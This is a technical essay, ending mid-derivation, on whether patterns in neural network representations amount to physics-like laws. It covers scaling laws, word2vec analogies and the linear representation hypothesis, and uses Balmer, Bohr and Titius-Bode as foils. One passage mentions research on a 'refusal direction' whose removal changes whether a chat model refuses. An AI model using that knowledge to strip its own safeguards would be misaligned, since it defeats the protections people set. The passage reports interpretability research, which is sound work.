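# The Search for Physics-Like General Laws of Neural Network Representations

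## What separates a law from a good fit

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. To produce an output, the network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called representations. Since the early 2010s, researchers have reported patterns in these representations that recur across networks. Concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of such lists, and networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The frequencies of those concepts roughly follow power laws, and prediction error falls along smooth curves as networks grow. Separately trained networks, sometimes with quite different training data, end up with similar internal geometry.

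Some researchers hope that these patterns are the beginnings of a physics of neural networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for what they call "learning mechanics". They note that Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm first found their laws as regularities in measurements, and the deeper explanations came later. But at least one regularity that astronomers admired looked about as good and later failed. A pattern in neural networks could therefore be a law, a curve that happens to fit over the measured range, or a result of the data that all the networks share.

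### Layers, activations and directions

A network does its work in layers. A simple layer takes in a vector x (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix W of parameters, adds another vector of parameters b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

a = σ(Wx + b)

The result a is the layer's activation vector, which becomes the input to the next layer. It has m entries, where m is the width, typically in the thousands for large language models. Modern architectures have more complicated layers, but each still passes on a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that point.

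A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a month". To say that a network stores a feature as a direction is to say that there is some vector d, of length 1, such that the dot product a·d (multiply matching entries, then add up) is large when the input mentions a month and small when it doesn't. To compare two directions u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by both lengths:

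cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because it doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

The parameters start at random values. Training then lowers the loss L, a single number for how badly the network does on its examples, by gradient descent. With θ standing for all the parameters together, each step is

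θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update takes a small step in the opposite direction, with its size set by the learning rate η. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing in this process is hidden. Physicists usually have to infer the equations of motion from observations, whereas in deep learning the equations are known from the start, and an experimenter can record every parameter and activation. The equations are still hard to analyze because they are nonlinear and coupled, involve a vast number of variables, and depend on data that nobody knows how to characterize simply. Because the equations are known, a regularity in representations should be derivable in principle, and it makes sense to ask whether anyone has derived it.

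### Power laws

In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power. A loss that falls as the number of parameters N grows is usually written as L = C × N^(−α), where α is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log C − α log N, a straight line with slope −α, so researchers often plot such data on log-log axes and look for a line.

In an invented case with C = 8 and α = 0.5, the loss is 0.8 at N = 100, 0.08 at N = 10,000 and 0.008 at N = 1 million, so every hundredfold increase in size cuts the loss tenfold. If we add a floor of 0.01 that growth cannot remove, the losses at N = 100, 1,000 and 10,000 become 0.81, 0.263 and 0.09. On log-log axes, a straight line through the two end points misses the middle one by less than 3 percent, so over this range the data look like a slightly shallower power law. But at N = 100 million, the same line gives a loss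 of 0.0011, while the true value is 0.0108, nearly ten times higher.

Simon and colleagues describe how, within one family of architectures, the loss of real networks follows power laws in network size, amount of data and computing power. Researchers fit similar curves to sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks they use to try to extract individual features from activation vectors. The exponents in these formulas come from fitting, and Simon and colleagues write that no existing theory can reliably predict them in advance across realistic settings.

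### Hydrogen: from a fit to a derivation

An empirical regularity is a pattern that recurs in measurements. A phenomenological fit describes the pattern with a formula whose constants researchers adjust to match it. A derived law follows from stated assumptions about the system, which also determine the numerical values of its constants before any comparison with the pattern.

Hot hydrogen gives off light at sharply defined wavelengths. Anders Ångström had measured four of them very exactly, and in 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found that all four equal one number, 3645.6 (in ten-millionths of a millimetre), times a simple fraction: 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. With 4/3 rewritten as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32, the numerators are successive squares and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. So for k = 3, 4, 5, 6:

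wavelength = B × k² / (k² − 4), with B = 3645.6

The constant B came straight out of Ångström's data. With it, the formula matched all four lines to within one part in 40,000.

Balmer then tried k = 7, and the formula gave a line he had never heard of. He supposed that either the conditions for producing it were unfavourable or the formula did not hold in general. But a colleague told him that Vogel and Huggins had already measured that line and others beyond it, some of them in starlight.

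| k | Formula | Measured | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | Ångström |
| 4 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 | Ångström |
| 5 | 4340 | 4340.1 | Ångström |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | Ångström |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | Vogel |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887.5 | Huggins |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | Huggins |
| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 | Huggins |
| 11 | 3770.2 | 3767.5 | Huggins |

That is an impressive result for a formula built on four numbers, although every line outside the fitted range falls slightly below the formula's prediction. Balmer noticed this and remarked that different observers seldom agreed exactly anyway. He left open, until there were more observations, whether another relation gradually replaced his further along the series.

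What he did not have was any reason for the formula. Niels Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, supplied one. He pictured hydrogen as a single electron circling a nucleus. By the electrodynamics of the day such an electron should radiate continuously and spiral inward, so Bohr assumed that only certain orbits are stable, numbered τ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and used Planck's constant h to fix which ones. Ordinary mechanics then gives the energy released in forming orbit τ as 2π²me⁴/(τ²h²), with m here the mass of the electron and e its charge. He assumed further that an electron dropping from orbit τ₁ to orbit τ₂ emits light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by h. Subtracting the two energies gives

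frequency = (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/τ₂² − 1/τ₁²)

With τ₂ = 2 this is Balmer's formula, and B is four times the speed of light divided by the factor in front. From the experimental values of e, m and h, Bohr calculated that factor as 3.1 × 10¹⁵, while the observed value was 3.290 × 10¹⁵. The 6 percent error is much larger than one part in 40,000, but Bohr had nothing to adjust, and the error was within the experimental uncertainty of the constants he used.

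The derivation also predicts lines outside Balmer's series. With τ₂ = 3 it gives an infrared series that Paschen had observed in 1908, and with τ₂ = 1 it gives one in the extreme ultraviolet that Bohr listed as still unobserved. Doubling the charge of the nucleus gives lines that Pickering had seen in a star and Fowler in a tube of mixed hydrogen and helium. Physicists generally ascribed these lines to hydrogen, but Bohr reassigned them to helium. He also explained why laboratory tubes showed only 12 lines of Balmer's series while some stars showed 33. The higher orbits are so wide that they only fit between the molecules of a very thin gas.

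Balmer had offered a generalization that replaced the 4 in the denominator with n² and kept B fixed. For n = 2 it agrees with Bohr's expression on every line, so measurements of that series could not distinguish them. For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives a first line at about 8,330 ångströms, while Bohr's gives one at about 18,750, in Paschen's infrared series.

### Planets: a fit that stayed a fit

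The Titius-Bode rule dates from the 1760s and 1770s. In the form that Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, give, a planet's distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, is

r = 0.4 + 0.15 × 2^i

with i = 1 for Venus, 2 for the Earth, 3 for Mars, and so on outward. Mercury needs i = −∞, for no better reason than that it fits. At i = 4 there was no planet. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6. In 1801 the asteroid Ceres turned up in the gap at 2.77, where the rule gives 2.8. On the evidence of 1801, then, the rule had two correct predictions outside its fitted data, and it would have been hard to argue that it was worth less than Balmer's formula would be in 1885. Then came Neptune, in 1846. The rule puts the next planet at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1.

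To examine why the Titius-Bode rule worked as well as it did, Hayes and Tremaine generated random systems of nine planets and threw out those in which two planets came too close together for stable orbits. They used a range of stricter and looser spacing criteria, kept 4,096 systems for each, and fitted a generalized form of the rule, a + b × c^i, to every system. With no restriction on spacing, the real Solar System fitted three to six times better than the average random one. Under the stricter restrictions this advantage largely disappeared, because if each planet clears a zone proportional to its distance from the Sun, tightly packed planets end up at distances in a constant ratio.

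The Solar System again fit much better than the other systems when each could have one gap and leave out its three worst-fitting planets. Hayes and Tremaine discount this result because astronomers had devised those exceptions to make the Solar System fit. They quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who said that fitting a three-parameter curve to ten points with three exceptions leads to "the far edge of the known world".

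The odds in favour of the Titius-Bode rule depend heavily on the rival it is compared with. As Hayes and Tremaine recount, the statistician I. J. Good compared it in 1969 with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale and found odds of between 300 and 700 to 1 in its favour. Efron's rival assumed only that the gaps between planets grow with distance from the Sun, and the odds dropped to 8 to 5. Hayes and Tremaine reject Efron's rival too, because it has no physical basis. For planets around other stars, *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) tests the rule against 900 random systems and concludes that the real systems which obey it are not random, because their planets influence one another. That may well be right, but it supports regular spacing in general rather than the specific numbers 0.4 and 0.15 or the doubling.

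### Four tests

The two histories suggest what to ask of a regularity in neural networks.

1. *Does it predict cases outside the fitted range?* For a scaling law, this means fitting the curve on small networks and writing down the loss of a much larger one before training it. Balmer's formula passed this kind of test at once. So did the Titius-Bode rule, twice, which is why a pass cannot settle the matter alone.
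2. *Does it survive changes of architecture and data?* Bohr's formula carried over from hydrogen to helium once he changed the nuclear charge. A pattern that appears only in one family of language models, or only with English web text, may belong to that family or that text.
3. *Are its constants predicted or fitted?* Exceptions count as fitted constants here. Mercury's −∞ is one.
4. *Have researchers excluded rival formulas?* The invented loss curve with a floor passes for a pure power law over two factors of ten. The rivals also need to be sensible ones, as the quarrel over planetary spacing showed.

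The second test is ambiguous because the literature uses "universality" in two senses. In one, separately trained networks learn the same features, or arrange them in the same geometry. In the other, which comes from physics, different systems belong to one universality class if they share the same exponents. For example, a fluid near its critical point shares exponents with certain magnets near theirs, although they are made of different materials. Simon and colleagues draw on both senses, and ask what the "representation universality classes" might be. Neither sense implies the other, since two networks could show the same exponent while representing different features, or share features while their losses fall at different rates.

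### Regularities with exceptions

Every proposed regularity in neural networks has exceptions, or at least cases nobody has checked. A strict view of laws would disqualify them all, but it would also disqualify most laws in biology and economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives as examples Mendel's laws and the economic law that, under perfect competition, rising demand for a commodity raises its price if supply stays the same. Philosophers usually take such laws to have exceptions, and two philosophers of science have proposed ways to accommodate them.

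Nancy Cartwright distinguishes phenomenological laws, which describe, from fundamental laws, which explain. Phenomenological laws can be true of actual cases. Fundamental laws have great explanatory power, but they describe the idealized objects in a model, and to explain something is to build a model in which the phenomenological law can be derived. In a later essay, Cartwright adds that even a true law of basic physics need not hold everywhere. On this view, an exception doesn't invalidate a derivation. For example, a theorem about infinitely wide networks remains true of those networks even if a real network behaves differently. The exception does cast doubt on whether the model resembles the real network, which only measurement can show. A fitted curve with a stated range may not explain anything, even if it is the most accurate description of real networks available.

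James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses a different criterion. He argues that a generalization is explanatory if it continues to hold under at least some interventions, meaning outside changes to one of its variables that affect the result only through that variable. The ideal gas law meets this criterion because heating a gas in a rigid container raises the pressure by the amount the law predicts. The correlation between falling barometers and coming storms does not, because air pressure drives both, and fixing the barometer's needle in place does not change the weather. Holding under changes in background conditions is not enough, since even an accidental generalization such as "all the coins in this pocket are dimes" stays true when Mars moves.

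Invariance in this sense comes in degrees, and Woodward allows a generalization to fail outside some domain and still explain what happens inside it. Scaling laws meet this criterion more easily than they meet the third test. Researchers can set the size of a network directly, so if the loss then changes as the curve predicts, the curve explains something over that range, even though its exponent is fitted. A mere resemblance between two networks meets the criterion much less easily. If both networks learned from overlapping text, that text may be a common cause, like the air pressure. Researchers can test this by changing the text for one network and training it again.

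## Word-vector arithmetic

The first of these regularities to become famous involved vectors for single words. In 2013, researchers led by Tomas Mikolov reported that taking a network's learned vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Critics soon found that the usual scoring method makes such sums look more accurate than they are. Theorists have since derived much of the pattern from counts of which words occur near each other.

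### How word2vec learns vectors

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced two simple networks. Neither has a nonlinear hidden layer, so training them on billions of words took little computation. One predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Both became known as word2vec, after the software that Mikolov's team released.

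Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, added negative sampling, the training method that most of the later theory assumes. Every word i has two vectors, v_i for its role as the central word and c_i for its role as a neighbour. Training draws some pairs of words that do occur near each other in the text, and others at random. With x standing for the dot product v_i · c_j, the loss is

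log(1 + e^(−x)) for a real pair, and log(1 + e^x) for a random pair

Gradient descent therefore raises x for pairs of words that appear near each other in the text and lowers it for pairs that don't. The vectors v_i are the embeddings, which usually have a few hundred dimensions. The loss does not involve analogies.

### King minus man plus woman

To answer "man is to king as woman is to ?", Mikolov and colleagues computed king − man + woman and looked for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. They left out the three words in the question. ("Man is to woman as king is to ?" leads to the same sum.)

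Suppose the vectors had only three dimensions, for royalty, femaleness and being a person, although real dimensions have no such labels. With man = (0, 0, 3), woman = (0, 1, 3) and king = (5, 0, 3), king − man + woman is (5, 1, 3). Let queen be (5, 3, 3) and prince (4, 0, 5).

| Word | Cosine with the sum | Cosine with king |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.986 | 1 |
| queen | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| prince | 0.924 | 0.937 |
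| woman | 0.535 | 0.488 |
| man | 0.507 | 0.514 |

The word most similar to king − man + woman is king itself, and queen ranks first only because the search excludes king. The addition still changes the result, since without it the closest other word to king would be prince.

The test set of Mikolov and colleagues has 19,544 questions of 14 types. Of these, 8,869 are about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway) and 10,675 are about grammar (great is to greater as tough is to tougher). Only the exact word counts as correct. Their largest skip-gram model, with 1,000 dimensions and trained on 6 billion words of Google News, answered 65.6 percent correctly. Random guessing would score close to zero because the vocabulary is so large. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 percentage points, so single offsets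 must have been fairly noisy. In one example, given Japan and sushi, a smaller model returned bratwurst for Germany, tapas for France and pizza for the USA.

### What the scores measure

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, dropped the rule that excludes words in the question as answers. The nearest word to the sum was then the third word of the question in 93 percent of cases and the second word in another 5 percent. The rule is defensible, since a person wouldn't answer with a word from the question either, but it leaves open how much of the success comes from the offset and how much from words like king and queen already being close together.

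Linzen compared addition with methods that ignore part of each analogy question. One method, which answers with the nearest neighbour of the third word, was right for 70 percent of plurals, presumably because "bananas" is close to "banana" regardless of the offset. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45 percent of plurals right. Averaged over all analogy types, though, addition got 60 percent right, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour method and 29 points more than a method that used the second and third words but not the first.

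Linzen also reversed every question. If adding one vector to each capital gives its country, subtracting that vector from the country should give the capital equally well, but accuracy fell from 90 to 53 percent for common capitals and from 69 to 17 percent for US cities and their states. The second drop is less surprising, because a single offset could lead from every city to its state only if cities in the same state, such as Sacramento and Fresno, had identical vectors.

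Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already explained why neighbours matter so much. Write the question as "a is to a* as b is to ?". If all vectors have length 1, the word w that best matches b − a + a* is the one that maximizes

cos(w, b) − cos(w, a) + cos(w, a*)

One large term can outweigh the other two. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", one model gave Iraq a score of 0.206 − 0.038 + 0.049 = 0.217 and the Iraqi city of Mosul a score of 0.244 − 0.031 + 0.031 = 0.244. Mosul scored higher only because it is closer to Baghdad, since its similarities to London and England are equal and cancel out.

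A purer test of directions looks for the word w for which w − b points the same way as a* − a, regardless of distance. On the questions from Mikolov's test set, this cut word2vec's accuracy from 62.7 to 14.5 percent. Levy and Goldberg attribute the drop to the method finding female words that needn't be royal. On another test, which supplies the candidate pairs and only requires ranking them, comparing directions did better than addition, by 44.8 to 38.5 percent. The directions therefore carry information about relations, but picking one word from a whole vocabulary also requires closeness.

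The accuracy of word-vector arithmetic depends heavily on the relation between the words. Levy and Goldberg got better results overall by multiplying and dividing the three similarities instead of adding and subtracting them. Even with this method, word2vec scored 91 percent on the capitals of common countries, 24 percent on turning adjectives into adverbs and 15 percent on currencies.

In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) used a broader test with 40 relations, 50 word pairs per relation and 98,000 questions. With vectors from GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, addition was about 59 percent accurate on inflections such as student and students, 26 percent on encyclopedic facts, and only 8 percent on derived words such as mad and madness. Accuracy fell as the distance between the third word and the right answer grew. The exclusion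 rule also makes some questions impossible, such as "snow is to white as sugar is to ?", because the right answer, white, is one of the excluded question words.

The vectors may still encode relations that addition fails to recover. According to Rogers and colleagues, Drozd and colleagues found in 2016 that a method trained on examples of a relation could recover some relations that addition missed. But the narrower claim that each relation corresponds to one constant offset fails, because a constant offset approximates a few relations well and many poorly.

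### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Levy and Goldberg also found that analogies don't require a neural network. They built long vectors directly from counts in Wikipedia, with one entry for each word that could appear at each of four nearby positions. With their multiplicative scoring, these vectors answered 68.2 percent of the questions in Mikolov's set, compared with 66.7 percent for word2vec. With plain addition, word2vec led by 62.7 to 45.1 percent. They concluded that word2vec preserves patterns already in the counts.

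The entries in those long vectors were pointwise mutual information, or PMI, with negative values set to zero. If P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(i, j) is how often i and j occur near each other, then

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

The denominator is the rate at which the pair would occur together by chance. A pair that occurs together ten times as often as that has a PMI of log 10, or about 2.3. The PMI is 0 for a pair that occurs together at the chance rate, and minus infinity for a pair that never occurs together.

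Word2vec leads to the same quantity. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, start from a result that Levy and Goldberg proved in another paper of 2014. Leaving out some technical weights, the average loss for words i and j is

P(i, j) log(1 + e^(−x)) + P(i) P(j) log(1 + e^x)

Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives e^x = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)), so the best value of x is the PMI. Word2vec is therefore trained to approximate the matrix of PMI values with dot products of short vectors, which is called factorizing the matrix.

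This turns the analogy into a statement about text. Since PMI(c, king) is the log of P(c | king) / P(c), subtracting the values for queen from those for king leaves

PMI(c, king) − PMI(c, queen) = log [ P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ]

If the ratio of a word's relative frequency near "king" to that near "queen" equals the corresponding ratio for "man" and "woman", and this holds for every word (such as "beard"), then the difference between the PMI rows for "king" and "queen" equals the difference between the rows for "man" and "woman". With enough dimensions to reproduce the PMI matrix exactly, the embeddings then satisfy king − queen = man − woman.

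In 2016, Arora and colleagues proposed a model to explain why the ratios agree and why the analogy still holds in a few hundred dimensions. In the model, each word has a hidden position in a semantic space, and text comes from a random walk through the space, so nearby words occur together more often. Assuming that the space looks the same in every direction, they derived that the dot products equal the PMI and that deviations from equal ratios have little effect on the analogy. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues object in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) that such a space would give every dimension the same weight in the PMI matrix, whereas the weights in real text vary widely.

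Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrases instead of the hidden space. Roughly, this means that "king" together with "woman" predicts about the same surrounding words as "queen" together with "man". From this they prove the linear relation, with explicit error terms. Their proof gives a precise condition that text must meet for an analogy to hold, but it does not explain why so much text meets it.

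### What word2vec learns in limited dimensions

In practice there are never enough dimensions to reproduce the PMI matrix. Karkada and colleagues computed the closest least-squares approximation possible with 200 dimensions, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The resulting vectors scored 8.4 percent on Mikolov's questions, while word2vec, trained on the same 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, scored 68.0 percent. The approximation does badly because pairs of words that almost never occur together have hugely negative PMI, and these pairs dominate the least-squares error. Setting negative values to zero raises the score only to 50.6 percent. So the PMI result describes the vectors word2vec would learn with unlimited dimensions, which are a poor guide to the ones it does learn.

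Karkada and colleagues approximate the loss instead of its solution. They replace each logarithm with the first terms of its Taylor series around x = 0, use a single vector per word in both roles, and choose weights that stop frequent pairs from dominating. The loss for each pair is then, up to constants, the squared distance between x and

M*(i, j) = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

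M* and PMI almost agree for word pairs that occur together at close to the chance rate. For a pair that occurs together at ten times that rate, M* is 1.64 and PMI is 2.3. For a pair that never occurs together, M* is −2 and PMI is minus infinity.

Standard algebra now gives the best solution in m dimensions. The eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix M* are perpendicular patterns of numbers over the vocabulary, and each has an eigenvalue that measures its weight in the matrix. The optimal embeddings use the m patterns with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns correspond roughly to biography, government and geography. Vectors computed this way directly from the counts scored 66.3 percent on the analogies, compared with 65.1 percent for vectors trained on the approximate loss.

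The mathematics also gives the order of learning. If training starts from very small random vectors, the strength of pattern k rises along an S-shaped curve from its initial value s² to its eigenvalue λ, in a time of about

(1/λ) × log(λ / s²)

With s² = 0.0001, a pattern with λ = 10 takes about 1.2 units of time and one with λ = 1 takes about 9.2. The network therefore learns the patterns one after another, starting with the largest λ. Karkada and colleagues do not fully prove part of the argument for random starting vectors, but the predicted curves match their training runs closely, even in the constants. This is a derived law by the standard of Bohr's hydrogen formula, because the eigenvalues are determined by the text rather than fitted to the embeddings. It holds for a slightly altered word2vec, and ordinary word2vec follows it with some mixing between the steps.

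The same work explains the critics' results. For each relation, Karkada and colleagues collected about 30 difference vectors, such as went − going. These behaved like random vectors plus one shared vector, and most of the shared part lay in a few patterns. As the number of dimensions grows, the embeddings first capture more of the shared part, then mostly add noise. The analogy score can still stay high because words spread out in more dimensions, so fewer competing words lie near the right answer. A relation can have a real common direction even when its offsets are far from equal.

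### Why independent attributes make differences add

The shared part still needs an explanation, and Korchinski and colleagues derive one from a model of text. They describe each word by n yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Their central assumption is that each attribute multiplies the rate at which two words occur together by a factor of its own, whatever the other attributes are:

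P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

In the simplest case, with yes and no equally common, F_k is 1 + s_k if the two words agree on attribute k and 1 − s_k if they differ. The strength of the attribute, s_k, is between 0 and 1.

Take two attributes, with invented strengths of 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. King and queen agree on royalty and differ in gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance. The full matrix of these ratios is:

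| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| **queen** | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| **man** | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| **woman** | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Dividing the king row by the queen row, entry by entry, gives 1.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67. Dividing man by woman gives the same four numbers, because the royalty factor cancels in both cases. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, so in the PMI matrix the rows satisfy king − queen = man − woman exactly. This equation doesn't hold in the original table, where king − queen is (0.64, −0.64, 0.16, −0.16) and man − woman is (0.16, −0.16, 0.64, −0.64).

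The step from rows to short embeddings is just as direct. If α_ik is +1 or −1 according to whether word i has attribute k, the logarithm of the product is a sum:

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁ α_i1 α_j1 + … + γₙ α_in α_jn, where γ_k = ½ log[(1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k)]

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors with n entries, where entry k for word i is √γ_k × α_ik. Changing a word's gender changes one entry by 2√γ_k and does not change the others, whether the word is "king" or "man". If yes and no are not equally common, each word contributes further terms of its own, but the differences still add.

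The model also explains how accuracy depends on the number of dimensions. Apart from a constant pattern, the table has a royalty pattern with eigenvalue 2.4, a gender pattern with eigenvalue 0.8, and a third pattern, with eigenvalue 0.48, that contrasts king and woman with queen and man. This third pattern is the product of the two attributes, and the parallelogram no longer holds once an embedding includes it. In the PMI matrix, its eigenvalue is exactly zero. Consistent with this, Korchinski and colleagues found that on Wikipedia, embeddings built from logarithms were more accurate than those built from the raw ratios, and that their accuracy levelled off at high dimension. For M*, the matrix that word2vec approximately learns, the parallelogram is only approximate. In the invented example, the first entries of king − queen and man − woman are 0.38 and 0.33, compared with 0.41 for both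 in the PMI matrix.

Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, randomly removed about 85 percent of the 4,096 possible words and added noise. Analogies still worked very well once the embeddings had at least 12 dimensions. They list two limitations of the model, which has more difficulty with words that have several meanings, such as "bank", and with attributes that only make sense within a category. The strengths s_k are inputs to the model, so it explains how a relation can have a constant offset but could not have predicted the 91 percent for capitals and 15 percent for currencies.

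### Deleting the pairs

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues tested whether word2vec learns the gender offset from sentences that mention a king and a queen together. They removed such pairs from the training text, and the analogies persisted. In James Woodward's terms, removing the pairs is an intervention, and the regularity is invariant under it.

The attribute model explains the result. The vector for "king" depends on how often the word occurs near every other word in the vocabulary, including "his", "beard" and "she", so deleting its co-occurrences with "queen" changes only one entry in a very long row. With n attributes there are 2ⁿ words, and the eigenvalues that carry the attributes grow in proportion to 2ⁿ. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes one entry per row, and Korchinski and colleagues show that this shifts the eigenvalues by an amount of order √(2ⁿ) at most.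 For n = 20, the shift is at most on the order of a thousand, while the eigenvalues are on the order of a million. The eigenvectors also barely change, as long as no two eigenvalues are nearly equal. The argument requires the altered entries to stay finite. Raw PMI fails this condition for pairs that never co-occur, but M* satisfies it.

Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on Wikipedia counts, deleting the pairs of one relation at a time, and accuracy hardly fell. At high dimension, the deletion adds noisy patterns that eventually spoil the analogies in both the model and the real data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends the explanation from yes-or-no attributes to continuous ones such as the time of year, which puts the months on a circle.

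### Arithmetic inside language models

Word2vec has one vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. In a large language model, a word's representation changes with its context, and the model learns from much more than word pairs. The derivations therefore don't automatically apply to large language models.

Some evidence suggests that language models use vector addition themselves. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-Style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how models complete relations, such as country to capital, from examples in the prompt. For capital cities, past tenses and uppercase letters, they found that an important step is a simple addition to the representation, usually by one of the model's feedforward layers. This happened when a model had to recall the answer from training, but not when it could copy the answer from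 the prompt. In one respect, this is a stronger finding than a word2vec analogy score, because the network performs the addition instead of the researcher. But it covers only a few relations, most of which were already easy for word vectors.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of how networks learn to predict the next word, and finds that concepts again emerge as the main patterns in the training statistics. Karkada and colleagues (2026) point to several studies in which language models learn simple correlations between words before more complicated ones. If the later learning builds on those correlations, some of word2vec's geometry should persist in much larger models. Their predictions from pair counts match language models' internal representations of months and years, and Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics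 Determine Embedding Geometry*, report similar matches for musical chords and stars. But these families of words have an unusually regular structure, so the matches are weaker evidence about irregular relations, such as that between a country and its currency.

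## The claim that concepts are directions

In word2vec, some relations between words correspond to roughly constant offsets between their vectors. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the representations inside large networks, where a feature such as "is in French" or "mentions a cat" is supposed to correspond to a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, and its meaning varies among them.

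### Four versions of the hypothesis

- *Offset.* Changing one feature and nothing else always shifts the representation in the same direction.
- *Probe.* A linear function of the representation recovers the feature. Researchers fit such a function, called a linear probe, to labelled examples.
- *Steering.* Adding a fixed vector to the representation while the network runs changes the output as if the feature had changed.
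- *Sparse sum.* The whole representation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and only a few of the weights are nonzero for any one input.

Suppose a network has two-dimensional representations and adds (1, 0) when a text mentions a cat and (0.6, 0.8) when the text is happy. A text about a happy cat then has the representation (1.6, 0.8). The dot product with the cat direction is a poor cat detector, since it gives 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it. The vector (1, −0.75) detects cats perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. But it is a bad vector for steering, because adding it to a representation also lowers the reading of the perfect happiness probe, (0, 1.25), by 0.94. Reading a feature and changing it can therefore require different vectors, even when the sum version holds exactly.

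Now let the network also add (0, 1) when a text mentions tennis. A perfect cat probe would need a dot product of 0 with both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), but only the zero vector meets both conditions. If each text has just one of the three features, you can still tell from the representation which one it is, because the three directions differ, but no linear probe can recover the cat feature exactly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (the network builds its vector by adding directions) from linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover each feature from the sum). Linear accessibility matters for the network's own computation as well as for researchers, because each layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix. It also requires more dimensions. With k features active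 at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k² for linear probes, but only in proportion to k if decoding can be nonlinear.

A probe can also detect a feature that the rest of the network doesn't use, in which case steering along the feature's direction has no effect on the output.

Researchers often move between versions of the claim without noticing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use as an example Arditi and colleagues' work on a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses requests. Arditi and colleagues added a vector to the representation in one experiment, where the vector's length mattered, and removed the part of the representation along that vector in another, where only its direction mattered. Both experiments worked, and the team reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues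 accept both operations but argue that they test different claims.

### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the offset, probe and steering versions are related in a language model's final layer. There the model has an output vector u(y) for every possible next word y. It compares these with its final representation h of the text so far:

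P(y) is proportional to e^(h · u(y))

They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or the French roi and reine. The concept has a linear representation if u(queen) − u(king), u(reine) − u(roi) and all the other differences are positive multiples of one vector g. A probe then follows at once, because the constant of proportionality cancels:

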